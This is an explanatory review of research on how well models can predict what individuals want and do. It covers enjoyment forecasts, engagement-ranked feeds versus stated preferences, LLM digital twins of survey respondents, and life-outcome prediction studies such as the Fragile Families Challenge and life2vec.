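People were still reluctant to rely on the system. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand.

### Forecasting one's own enjoyment

People can't sample a vacation or a marriage before choosing it, so they have to guess how they will feel. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) compared two kinds of information for making that guess. According to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009), undergraduate women in the first experiment each went on a five-minute "speed date" with a male student. Beforehand, some saw the man's photograph and a short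 profile with details such as his age, height, hometown and favorite film and food. The others saw only a rating from 1 to 100 of how much another woman had enjoyed her own date with him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, and rated it afterwards.

Women who had seen another woman's rating of a date forecast their own enjoyment with 49% less error than women who had seen the man's profile. Yet according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 75% of the women thought the profile was the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would be the better guide to a future one.

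In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and were told that someone would use it to sort them into personality type A, B or C. All of them were given the unflattering type C. Some had read descriptions of all three types before predicting how they would feel about a C, while the others knew only how one earlier student had felt on getting one. The students who knew only the earlier student's reaction made forecasts with 63% less error.

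The samples were small. News reports mention 33 women in the dating experiment, but the paper's abstract gives 25. There were eight men, so perhaps the other eight women went first to supply the ratings. With 25 women in two groups, the 49% reduction is a very imprecise estimate. If the errors followed a bell curve around zero, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

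The women in both groups made their own forecasts, so the experiment compared two kinds of information rather than two forecasters. Seeing another woman's rating may also have helped partly because it corrected a shared mistake. National Geographic reports that the women underestimated how much they would enjoy the date. Another woman's rating already reflects that unexpected enjoyment, much as a record of past theses includes the delays that students leave out of their plans.

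How much better would a model with thousands of ratings do? Suppose each woman's rating of a man differs from the average woman's by a typical amount τ, and these differences are unrelated. A woman who adopts one stranger's rating as her forecast will typically be wrong by √2 × τ, because both women's quirks contribute. If she adopts the average of n strangers' ratings, her typical error is

τ √(1 + 1/n).

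With a very large n, the error shrinks to τ, only 29% less than with a single stranger. To do better, a model needs information about how her taste differs from other people's, which the four ratings supplied in the joke study.

Gilbert tells Lambert in *Pleasure by Proxy* that the method works poorly when reactions vary widely, and that the other person's experience must be recent because people are bad at remembering how happy they were. Gilbert also guesses that two random people who ranked every possible human experience from best to worst would agree 99%. That may be right for a list that includes both a weekend in Paris and gallbladder surgery, but people usually choose between more similar options, such as Paris and Rome, and for those they need to know about the small part of taste that people don't share.

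In *Predicting what we will like* (2015), Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues followed this up and concluded that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend. Wilson and Gilbert worked on both papers, so the second is not an independent replication.

### The inversion problem

A rating given after a date measures what the forecast was about, but online platforms mostly have records of what people clicked, watched or bought, and use them to decide what people want. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that this confuses two tasks. Predicting the next click is a pure prediction problem, because the data contain clicks. Finding out what someone wants is an "inversion problem", because the data don't contain wants, which are mental states that have to be inferred from behavior.

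They compare this to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, which is useless until physics converts the time into a distance, allowing for the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. Behavior needs a similar conversion, using theory from psychology. More behavioral data will improve forecasts of behavior but won't supply that theory.

Their example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner loves Doritos and can't stop eating them once a bag is open, so has always kept only a few small bags in the house. Because the small bags empty quickly, the pantry orders large ones, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

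Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. They concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, whatever those may be. A skeptic could reply that the owner's wish to eat fewer Doritos is just another, weaker impulse.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of someone scrolling through posts. The user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the model treats the deliberate side's preferences as the real ones. After each post, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. The post also hooks the impulsive side with probability p, in which case the user goes on to the next one even if the deliberate side wants to stop. Each post is worth v on average while the deliberate side is interested and nothing afterwards,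 and it takes time that would be worth W elsewhere.

In this model, a user reads 1/(1 − q) posts on average while interested, and then another p/(1 − p) that they don't want. The average value of a session to the deliberate side is therefore

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and suppose the platform gradually makes its posts harder to resist.

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts per session | Value of a session to the user |
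|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29, if the user opened the app | −9 |

As p rises to 0.9, sessions get longer, and the platform could easily conclude that users are happier. At 0.95, the user's deliberate side, which decides whether to open the app, foresees what will happen and stops opening it. This matches the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

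Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If p stays at 0.5 and the posts become more interesting, so that q rises to 0.95, the user reads 21 posts and the session is worth 19. A platform that measured only session length would record 19 posts in the other case and 21 in this one, and would have little reason to suspect that this user gets 19 times as much out of the session.

The model doesn't quite cover a person who opens an app every day and wishes they didn't use it. In the model, the deliberate side decides whether to open the app, so this person would never open it. People who say this are probably in different situations. One enjoys the first ten minutes, resents the next forty, and would like the app to cut them off. Another opens the app without deciding to and would welcome a blocker. A third says they want to quit because it sounds respectable, and would turn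 off a blocker within an hour.

A good click-prediction model would correctly predict that all of these people will open the app tomorrow. It would probably be more accurate than they are, since people in Dunning's experiments predicted their own good behavior poorly. But its forecast would be the same for each of them, so it wouldn't help decide who should get the blocker.

Other evidence could help, such as who installs a blocker and leaves it on, or how people say they feel after a month without the app. *The Inversion Problem* cites two randomized experiments in which people who disconnected from social media ended up happier. The 2022 paper describes the same experiments more cautiously, saying that people did not appear less happy and that some appeared happier. These results are averages, so they don't establish what any particular user wants.

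### Feeds ranked by clicks and feeds ranked by stated values

Several studies have asked users about the posts that engagement algorithms choose for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets that would have been shown by Twitter's algorithm, which selected tweets by predicting engagement such as replies and retweets. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

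Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so it clearly predicted something about behavior. But it was barely better than recency at choosing tweets that users said they wanted. They rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 lower.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so the preferences people state are not necessarily admirable. With only about twenty tweets to choose from, we can't tell from these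 feeds how users would respond to civil tweets from their opponents.

*The Inversion Problem* describes a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues that suggests the opposite. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the posts, but users said they valued both groups' posts equally. The researchers attribute the bias to fast, automatic clicking, because they found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more carefully. So people may reject a racial bias on reflection but keep a political one.

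In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested algorithms that recommend what people would like to want. They first had 898 people rate 52 news posts for how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one set of models on each kind of rating. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and were then recommended one of ten articles they hadn't seen. Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models picked different articles.

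| Outcome | Article they "actually" wanted | Article they "ideally" wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the "actual" articles more but thought the "ideal" ones were better for them. They gave both reports honestly, straight after reading. Khambatta and colleagues side with the ideals, but their results could also mean that the group shown the "actual" articles got what it wanted.

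The ideals may also not have been very personal. When the researchers checked their models on the first group, the article the model chose for each person scored 68 out of 100 for "ideal" interest, while recommending the single most popular article to everyone scored 65. For "actual" interest the gap was wider, at 59 against 52. People may differ less in what they would like to be interested in than in what actually interests them. If so, much of serving someone's ideals is knowing what most people think they ought to read.

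Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, looked for the same conflict in Americans aged 18 to 24. Their participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. The researchers analyzed interviews with only 20 people and excluded anyone without such a gap, though this ruled out only four of the 38 people who passed the other checks.

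All of this assumes that people can say what they want when asked, but *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they often can't, at least at first. In the study, 400 people described their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky, and a language model built it from real posts. People wrote things like "funny posts" without considering, for example, how much sarcasm they would put up with. A language model then interviewed half of them, asking what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of post would help or spoil it. Of these, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the first, and 23% had no preference. The other half received similar instructions in writing instead, and their preferences split about evenly.

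The interview did modestly better, which suggests that people's first account of what they wanted was incomplete and that a model could improve on it. But the model did so by asking them questions and using their answers.

### Would a perfect forecaster of clicks know the person better?

Suppose a model could predict every click a person will make. The argument that it would know them better than they know themselves starts from the fact that people spend time on what they click, but can say they value serious journalism without reading any. If someone has said for ten years that they want to read poetry but has never opened a book of it, their behavior may reflect their taste more accurately than their stated ambition does. People also predict their own enjoyment badly, and participants in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment did enjoy the tempting articles more.

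The case against behavioral models is that two people can click on exactly the same things but want different things. One may enjoy the posts while the other wishes they had gone to bed. Even a perfect forecast of clicks would be identical for both, so it wouldn't show this difference, which either person could easily explain.

The second argument seems stronger when the forecaster has only click data. It would be harder to dismiss a forecaster that predicted everything a person does, including whether they will delete the app, what they will tell a friend about it, and how they would answer a careful interview. As a practical step in this direction, *The Inversion Problem* recommends surveying a small number of users about what they value and applying the results to similar users and posts. Such a survey might show that 50-year-olds regret the Doritos and teenage athletes don't.

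A model trained this way could well be more accurate than someone's hurried first answer about what they want, as the interviews about feeds suggest. But nobody could show that it was more accurate than their considered answer, because that answer is the best measure available so far of what they want.

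## Language models that imitate a particular person

A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers give someone a long survey, put the answers into the model's prompt, and ask it to predict the person's answers to questions left out of the prompt. Companies already sell simulated respondents to market researchers. Because a twin's answers can be checked one by one against the real person's, twins are a good test of how much a model can learn about an individual from what that individual says.

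### Building a twin

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant first talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which started with the person's life story and then covered family, work, health, money, religion and politics. It also made up about 80 follow-up questions per person. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

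Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and attitudes. They also took a Big Five test, played five short games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Making the twin requires no training. The researchers pasted the whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to answer as this person would, and added up to four survey questions with their answer options. To see what the interview contributed, they also made twins from other material, such as a few demographic facts or the person's answers to the rest of the survey. The prompts never included the survey answers the twins had to predict.

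In a sample of 200 participants, the interview transcripts stated the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and stated or implied the answers to 41%. One participant had been on disability for 17 years, so the model could infer that this person had no supervisor at work. Another described being very liberal on almost everything, which suggests an opinion on the death penalty. The interviews covered facts and habits much better than political attitudes. On questions that the transcripts neither answered nor clearly implied, the interview twins still did about 5 percentage points better than twins given only demographics.

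The interview could also have been much shorter. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### The person's own consistency as a yardstick

In the current version of the study, participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. No interview could predict the random part of these mismatches, so Park and colleagues divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own test-retest consistency. A score of 100% means the twin matches the person's first answers as often as the person's second answers do.

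The 2024 version reported a score of 85% for the interview twins. Since then, the researchers have dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated interview questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. They have also rebuilt the twins, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. The table shows the share of survey answers that each kind of twin got right, with the score relative to the person's own consistency in brackets.

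| What the twin was given | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 56.2% (71%) | 60.4% (77%) |
| A short self-description | 56.2% (71%) | 59.7% (76%) |
| The person's other survey answers | 64.9% (82%) | 69.3% (88%) |
| The interview | 65.6% (83%) | 69.4% (88%) |
| The interview and other survey answers | 68.3% (86%) | 72.8% (92%) |

The figures in brackets overstate how well the twins predict individuals, because giving everyone the most common answer to each question would be right 59.3% of the time, which is already about 75% of participants' own consistency. GPT-4o did worse than that when it had only demographics. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and participants' own consistency of 79.5% a twin closes. Claude Opus 5.5 closes about a twentieth of the gap with demographics, half with the interview, and two thirds with the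 interview and survey answers together. So the best twins clearly learned something about the individuals, though less than "92%" suggests.

The study also allows a rough comparison between the twins and the people they imitate. Park and colleagues scored the twins against the answers participants gave in the second session, two weeks after they supplied the data. The best twins got 70.7% right, while the participants' own first answers, used as a forecast, got 79.5%. The comparison favored the participants, since some may have remembered their first answers.

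A model can in principle predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, although consistency is usually treated as a ceiling. Suppose someone is torn about a question and says "agree" 80% of the time, at random. Two of their answers will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 80% of the time. Dividing the model's accuracy by the person's consistency gives a score of 118%, but the model would be predicting only the person's usual answer, which the person could also report.

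The ratio can also mislead because it is an average of each person's ratio, so a few people with erratic answers can push it up. On the Big Five test, the best twins scored 100%, although their raw correlation with participants was 0.86 and participants' correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.95. The twins' average error on the five-point scale was 0.47, while participants differed from their own earlier scores by an average of 0.30.

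### Real money

The games are the part of the study closest to predicting actions. In one, participants decided how to split $5 with a stranger. In others, they chose whether to trust a partner, contribute to a common pool or cooperate when betrayal paid more. Their bonus depended on these choices.

| Prediction of choices in the games | Average error (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
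| The average participant's choice | 0.28 |
| Twin given demographics | 0.27 |
| Twin given the interview | 0.28 |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The person's own choice two weeks apart | 0.21 |

Two hours of conversation did not help, and the twins did about as well as assuming that everyone is average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behavior when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also chose the most profitable option more often than people did. Five small games are a narrow test of behavior, but the result fits Dunning's experiments, in which people's good intentions were a poor guide to what they did. What someone had done before in the same game was a much better guide.

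### Accuracy and correlation

The other large body of evidence comes from a group based mainly at Columbia University. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The survey took about two and a half hours over four sessions. The last session repeated 88 of the questions, including a series of classic psychology experiments, so the data set includes a benchmark for how consistently participants answer.

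Toubia and colleagues gave twins partial credit for near misses. If a person answered 5 on a 7-point scale and the twin answered 6, the twin was off by one sixth of the range and scored 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%, which is 88% of the 81.7% that people's second answers scored against their first. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the people's score.

The group then tested the twins on new material in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the same people back for 19 preregistered studies, with the outcomes and main analysis fixed in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes toward hiring by algorithm. Each person's twin, built with GPT-4.1 from all their earlier answers, answered the same questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same model with either 14 demographic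 facts about the person or no information about them.

| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. They also raised the correlation, but only to 0.20. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 would put about 56 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, compared with 55 for demographics alone.

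A model can be 75% accurate and still barely correlate with the people it imitates, as the invented ratings in the table below illustrate. Four people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and each cell gives the person's rating and then the twin's.

| Person | "I care about my family" | "I enjoy waiting in line" | "I like trying new food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, twin 7 | 2, twin 1 | 4, twin 4 |
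| Ben | 7, twin 6 | 1, twin 1 | 5, twin 4 |
| Cara | 6, twin 7 | 2, twin 2 | 5, twin 5 |
| Dev | 6, twin 6 | 1, twin 2 | 4, twin 5 |

No twin is off by more than one point, and their average accuracy is 92%, because almost everyone loves their family and hates waiting in line. But the twins' answers don't track the differences between people. Ana and Ben care about family more than Cara and Dev do, yet the twins of each pair average 6.5. The same happens with the other two statements, so for every statement, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is exactly zero.

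In Ana's row, both Ana and Ana's twin rate family high, waiting low and food in between. The correlation between a person's ratings and their twin's across the three statements is about 0.99 for each of the four people, although the twins contain no information about how one person differs from another.

The two groups report such different correlations mainly because Park and colleagues take one person at a time and correlate across questions or traits, while Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people. The Big Five results from Stanford show how much this choice matters. Twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with their participants, but their average error was 0.65, exactly what one would get by assigning every participant the sample's average scores.

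Twins can also get better at showing how people differ from one another without becoming much more accurate. In one of the 19 studies, people rated how much they felt a lack of control over their lives. When the twins were based on the full set of answers instead of demographics, their correlation with the real ratings rose from 0.11 to 0.56, but their accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

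Correlation across people is a better measure than accuracy of whether a model captures a particular person, because it gives no credit for predicting what is true of nearly everybody. Accuracy can also show this if it is reported with the score from always giving the most common answer, as in the Stanford study.

### When personal information helps

The two groups' results differ, even allowing for their different measures. Peng and colleagues found that their full twins' answers were closer on average to those of the model with no personal information (a gap of 0.18 on a 0 to 1 scale) than to those of the real people (0.25). Park and colleagues found this problem only in twins built from demographics, whose answers matched a generic model's 75% of the time and the person's 61%. Twins with the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic model 64%.

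Better models explain at most some of this. The Columbia group tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.23. The Stanford group's older GPT-4o twins also gained more than nine points from the interview.

How closely the input relates to the question is probably more important. A Stanford twin predicting someone's opinion on sex before marriage could see that person's opinion on sex between young teenagers, along with a long talk about religion and politics. The Columbia studies asked about new topics, and a person's numeracy score or taste for uniqueness may have little relevance to them. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) supports this explanation. Its twins predicted Big Five answers nearly as well from a subset of closely related information as from everything available, and worse from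 demographics alone.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) used language models to imitate individual chief financial officers and predict their answers to a survey about their expectations. The predictions were best when the model could see the executive's answers to earlier surveys, and poor for executives answering for the first time. Part of this success may come from executives giving similar answers each time, since a person's last answer to a question is often a good forecast of their next one even without a language model.

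The Stanford and Columbia groups both had to collect data specifically for their twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) instead uses existing panel surveys, in which the same people answer questions year after year, so the model has data on how each person's opinions and behavior have changed.

The two groups also have different stakes in the result. Three of the Stanford researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, and a fourth owns shares in it. The Stanford group designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterward.

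### The people twins get wrong

Other models have shown the same pattern of high accuracy and low correlation. Zhang and Ma ran six language models on the Twin-2K-500 questions. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers were medium to large, which is consistent with the invented table.

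The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes in the 19 Columbia studies. Some reduction in variation is reasonable, since the best guess about someone the model knows little about is close to the average. But it means that twins are worst at describing unusual people, for whom personal knowledge would be most valuable.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 myPersonality users and had them fill in a 60-question Big Five test as each user. For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution. However, its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The users in this sample were unusually open, so a model that assumed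 everyone was open would have a low average error. Gemma, a much smaller model, had an error of 0.47 without seeing any posts. These models are old or small by current standards, and stronger ones might use the posts better, but average error alone could not show whether they did.

Other errors occur because the model knows things the person does not. In one classic experiment, people estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls their guesses up or down. Of the twins in the Twin-2K-500 data, 98.8% gave the right answer, 54, so the number they had seen made no difference. In another question, a flu kills 10% of those affected, and a vaccine prevents it but itself kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, against 4% of their twins. A model has trouble imitating a person's ignorance or mistakes, even when it is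 given their answers to dozens of test questions.

Twins can still be useful to someone who needs only averages. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, found that twins can reproduce the average effects of experiments while providing little information about which individuals differ from those averages. They point out that randomly shuffling the simulated answers among the participants would not change the average effect. Newer models and richer personal information improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed.

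### Twins built from behavior

Nearly all of these twins learn from what people say about themselves, so they also learn people's mistakes about themselves. One participant in the Stanford study told the interviewer, "I usually vote in every election." The model treated this as good evidence that the person had voted in 2016. The study counts that prediction as correct if the person also reported voting in the survey. Since some people in Pew's survey claimed votes that the official records did not show, a twin could be scored as correct for repeating a false claim.

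Behavioral records would avoid this problem, and Park and colleagues suggest adding them. They cite *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), which describes a system that monitors a person's screen and writes statements about their habits, beliefs and preferences, each with a level of confidence. Its creators found that the statements were accurate and that the confidence levels were well matched to how often the statements were right.

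In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) predicted what people would do next. They recorded a month of phone use by 20 people, 1,800 hours in all, and had a model turn the screenshots into descriptions of about 360,000 actions. Their predictor first reasons about what the user is doing now and uses that reasoning to search its notes on the user's past. The notes might say that a researcher tends to message coauthors after reading harsh reviews. The predictor then combines the notes with the current situation to predict the next few actions. Users don't have to label anything for training, because the system can wait to see what they do, and a second model then scores how similar the prediction was to their actual actions, from 0 to 1.

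When trained on a single user, the predictor scored 39% higher than the best method that only prompted an existing model. Still, only 17% of its predictions scored 0.5 or more, or 26% when it was highly confident. A score of 0.5 is a loose match. Two sequences that scored 0.52 both moved between a cricket match and a work dashboard, but most of the individual steps differed. But a phone user could do thousands of different things at any moment, so chance would almost never produce a match.

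The users did not try to predict their own actions, and few people could say what they will tap next. A fairer test would use behavior over a longer period, such as the hours someone will spend on social media next week, and compare the person's own forecast with those of two digital twins, one built from their interview and the other from their phone records. No study of digital twins appears to have done this. The interview twin's forecast might well be as optimistic as the person's, because it would be based on their own account.

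## How predictable one person can be

If someone moves house next spring because a parent who is healthy today falls ill, a model with ten years of their phone records may not predict the move, and the person could not predict it either. How much better a model can predict people's lives than they can themselves depends partly on how predictable those lives are.

### Three reasons predictions fail

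A prediction about a person can fail because the data left something out, because the model used the data badly, or because a later event changed the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a 9-year-old will get good grades at 15. The child may already have troubles at home that appear in no record. The model may give too much weight to early test scores. Or the child may do well until a parent dies four years later.

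Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these errors mathematically. They call people "observationally identical" if every variable in the data has the same value for them. A model must give such people the same prediction, and the one with the smallest squared error is their average outcome. The expected squared error of any model is therefore

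E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

where Y is the outcome, X the data and f(X) the prediction. The first term on the right is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. The other is the gap between the model's predictions and those people's true averages. If two identical-looking children end up with grade averages of 2.5 and 3.5, the best prediction for both is 3.0, with an average squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 has an error of 0.29, and a better model could remove only the extra 0.04.

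Lundberg and colleagues call the 0.25 "irreducible error", but it is irreducible only for a given set of data. Some of it comes from facts that a better survey could have recorded, and some from later events that no survey could record. Adding questions reduces it but can increase the model's own errors. A survey with 12,942 yes-or-no questions has 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so a model has almost no people with identical answers to learn from.

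### Predicting how children and families will fare

That was the number of variables in the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and, later, the children themselves, and had tested the children and visited their homes. Teams received data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age 9, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15:

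- the child's grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family had been through an eviction
- material hardship, such as trouble paying bills
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

Teams could also see the outcomes for half of the families, which made the task easier than a true forecast. The organizers scored the 160 entries by R² on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which would place 65 children in 100 on the correct side of the median for grades.

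A simple benchmark did nearly as well using the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus the same outcome, or a similar one, at age 9. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, though their methods varied widely. All the teams did worst on unusual cases, such as children with very high or low grades and the few families that had been evicted.

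Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, found much the same for 484 outcomes from the same study, which suggests that the six outcomes were not unusually hard to predict. They tried up to 15,160 models for each outcome, and the median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model was no better than predicting the average. A regression on a single variable did almost as well as the chosen model, with a median difference of 0.01.

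Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). These tend to persist or to develop steadily. For height, the child's sex and their height relative to other children at age 9 were enough to match the best model. Cantrell and colleagues note that public agencies often forecast only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier than forecasting six years ahead. They also left out some of the newest methods.

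Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed, choosing many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted. Some had suffered a serious setback after age 9. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Other causes were trivial. Charles, whose predicted grade average was 3.15, reported 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

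In other cases the cause was already present, but the survey missed it or recorded it too coarsely. An elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school every morning while Lola's mother was in trouble, and Lola's grades were well above the prediction. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police, so Hennessey's situation was probably much worse than that of most children who gave the same answer.

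These explanations came after the fact, and families who know a child's grades can usually find a reason for them. To reduce one source of bias, the researchers had someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview. They did not find a handful of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better.

When Bella was 9, she and her parents could not have foreseen her father's death, and the model could not have predicted it either. At 13, Bella would have known about it, but it would be missing from a model's data that ended at age 9. People's advantage over a model in predicting their own lives should therefore grow as the model's data gets older.

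### Records for a whole population

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, argued that more detailed records give a different result. They used Danish registers of work, income and hospital visits from 2008 to 2015, and turned each event, such as a month's salary or a diagnosis, into a short sentence of invented words. They then trained life2vec, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), to fill in missing words and recognize when events were out of order.

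The main test of the model life2vec was to predict which adults under 56 would die within four years of January 1, 2016. The measure of accuracy was the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, adjusted for people who had emigrated or disappeared from the records. life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines, which included actuarial life tables, logistic regression and other neural networks. It also predicted people's answers to four questions about extraversion better than chance.

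The score of 0.41 for deaths is modest. Its square, about 0.17, is close to the best R² for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, though the outcomes are too different for an exact comparison. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who died although the model had rated them low-risk. Two died in accidents, which no record from before 2016 could have contained. The other three died of brain cancer, cervical cancer and a heart attack, which may already have been developing without any sign in the registers.

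A newer model, *LifeSentence* (2026), uses long-running surveys to predict the next event in a person's life. It correctly predicted both the type of event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, more than twice as often as the next-best method. This task differs from forecasting over a fixed period, since the next event may be soon and may be common, such as finishing school.

### Births and stated intentions

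A Dutch competition put life2vec's approach to a harder test and compared it with people's stated plans. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 147 researchers' attempts to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One group of models used survey data from 1,382 participants whose outcomes were known, and the other used government registers covering about 6 million people.

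Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Survey: age, gender, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 |
| Survey: stated intention to have a child, and when | 0.64 |
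| Survey: best model | 0.76 |
| Registers: the same basic facts as in the first row | 0.19 |
| Registers: transformer trained on life events, in the style of life2vec | 0.57 |
| Registers: best model | 0.59 |

The best register model was an ensemble of decision trees. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of the people it predicted would have one did not. The best survey model identified 66%, and it was wrong about only 9% of the people it predicted would have a child.

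This comes close to the test that the studies of purchases and votes lacked, because it compares people's stated plans, after a statistical correction, with their records. The survey and register scores in the table are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22% of the survey group had a child, compared with 15% of the population. When the researchers adjusted the survey data to match the 15%, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63. The score for stated intentions alone might fall below 0.59.

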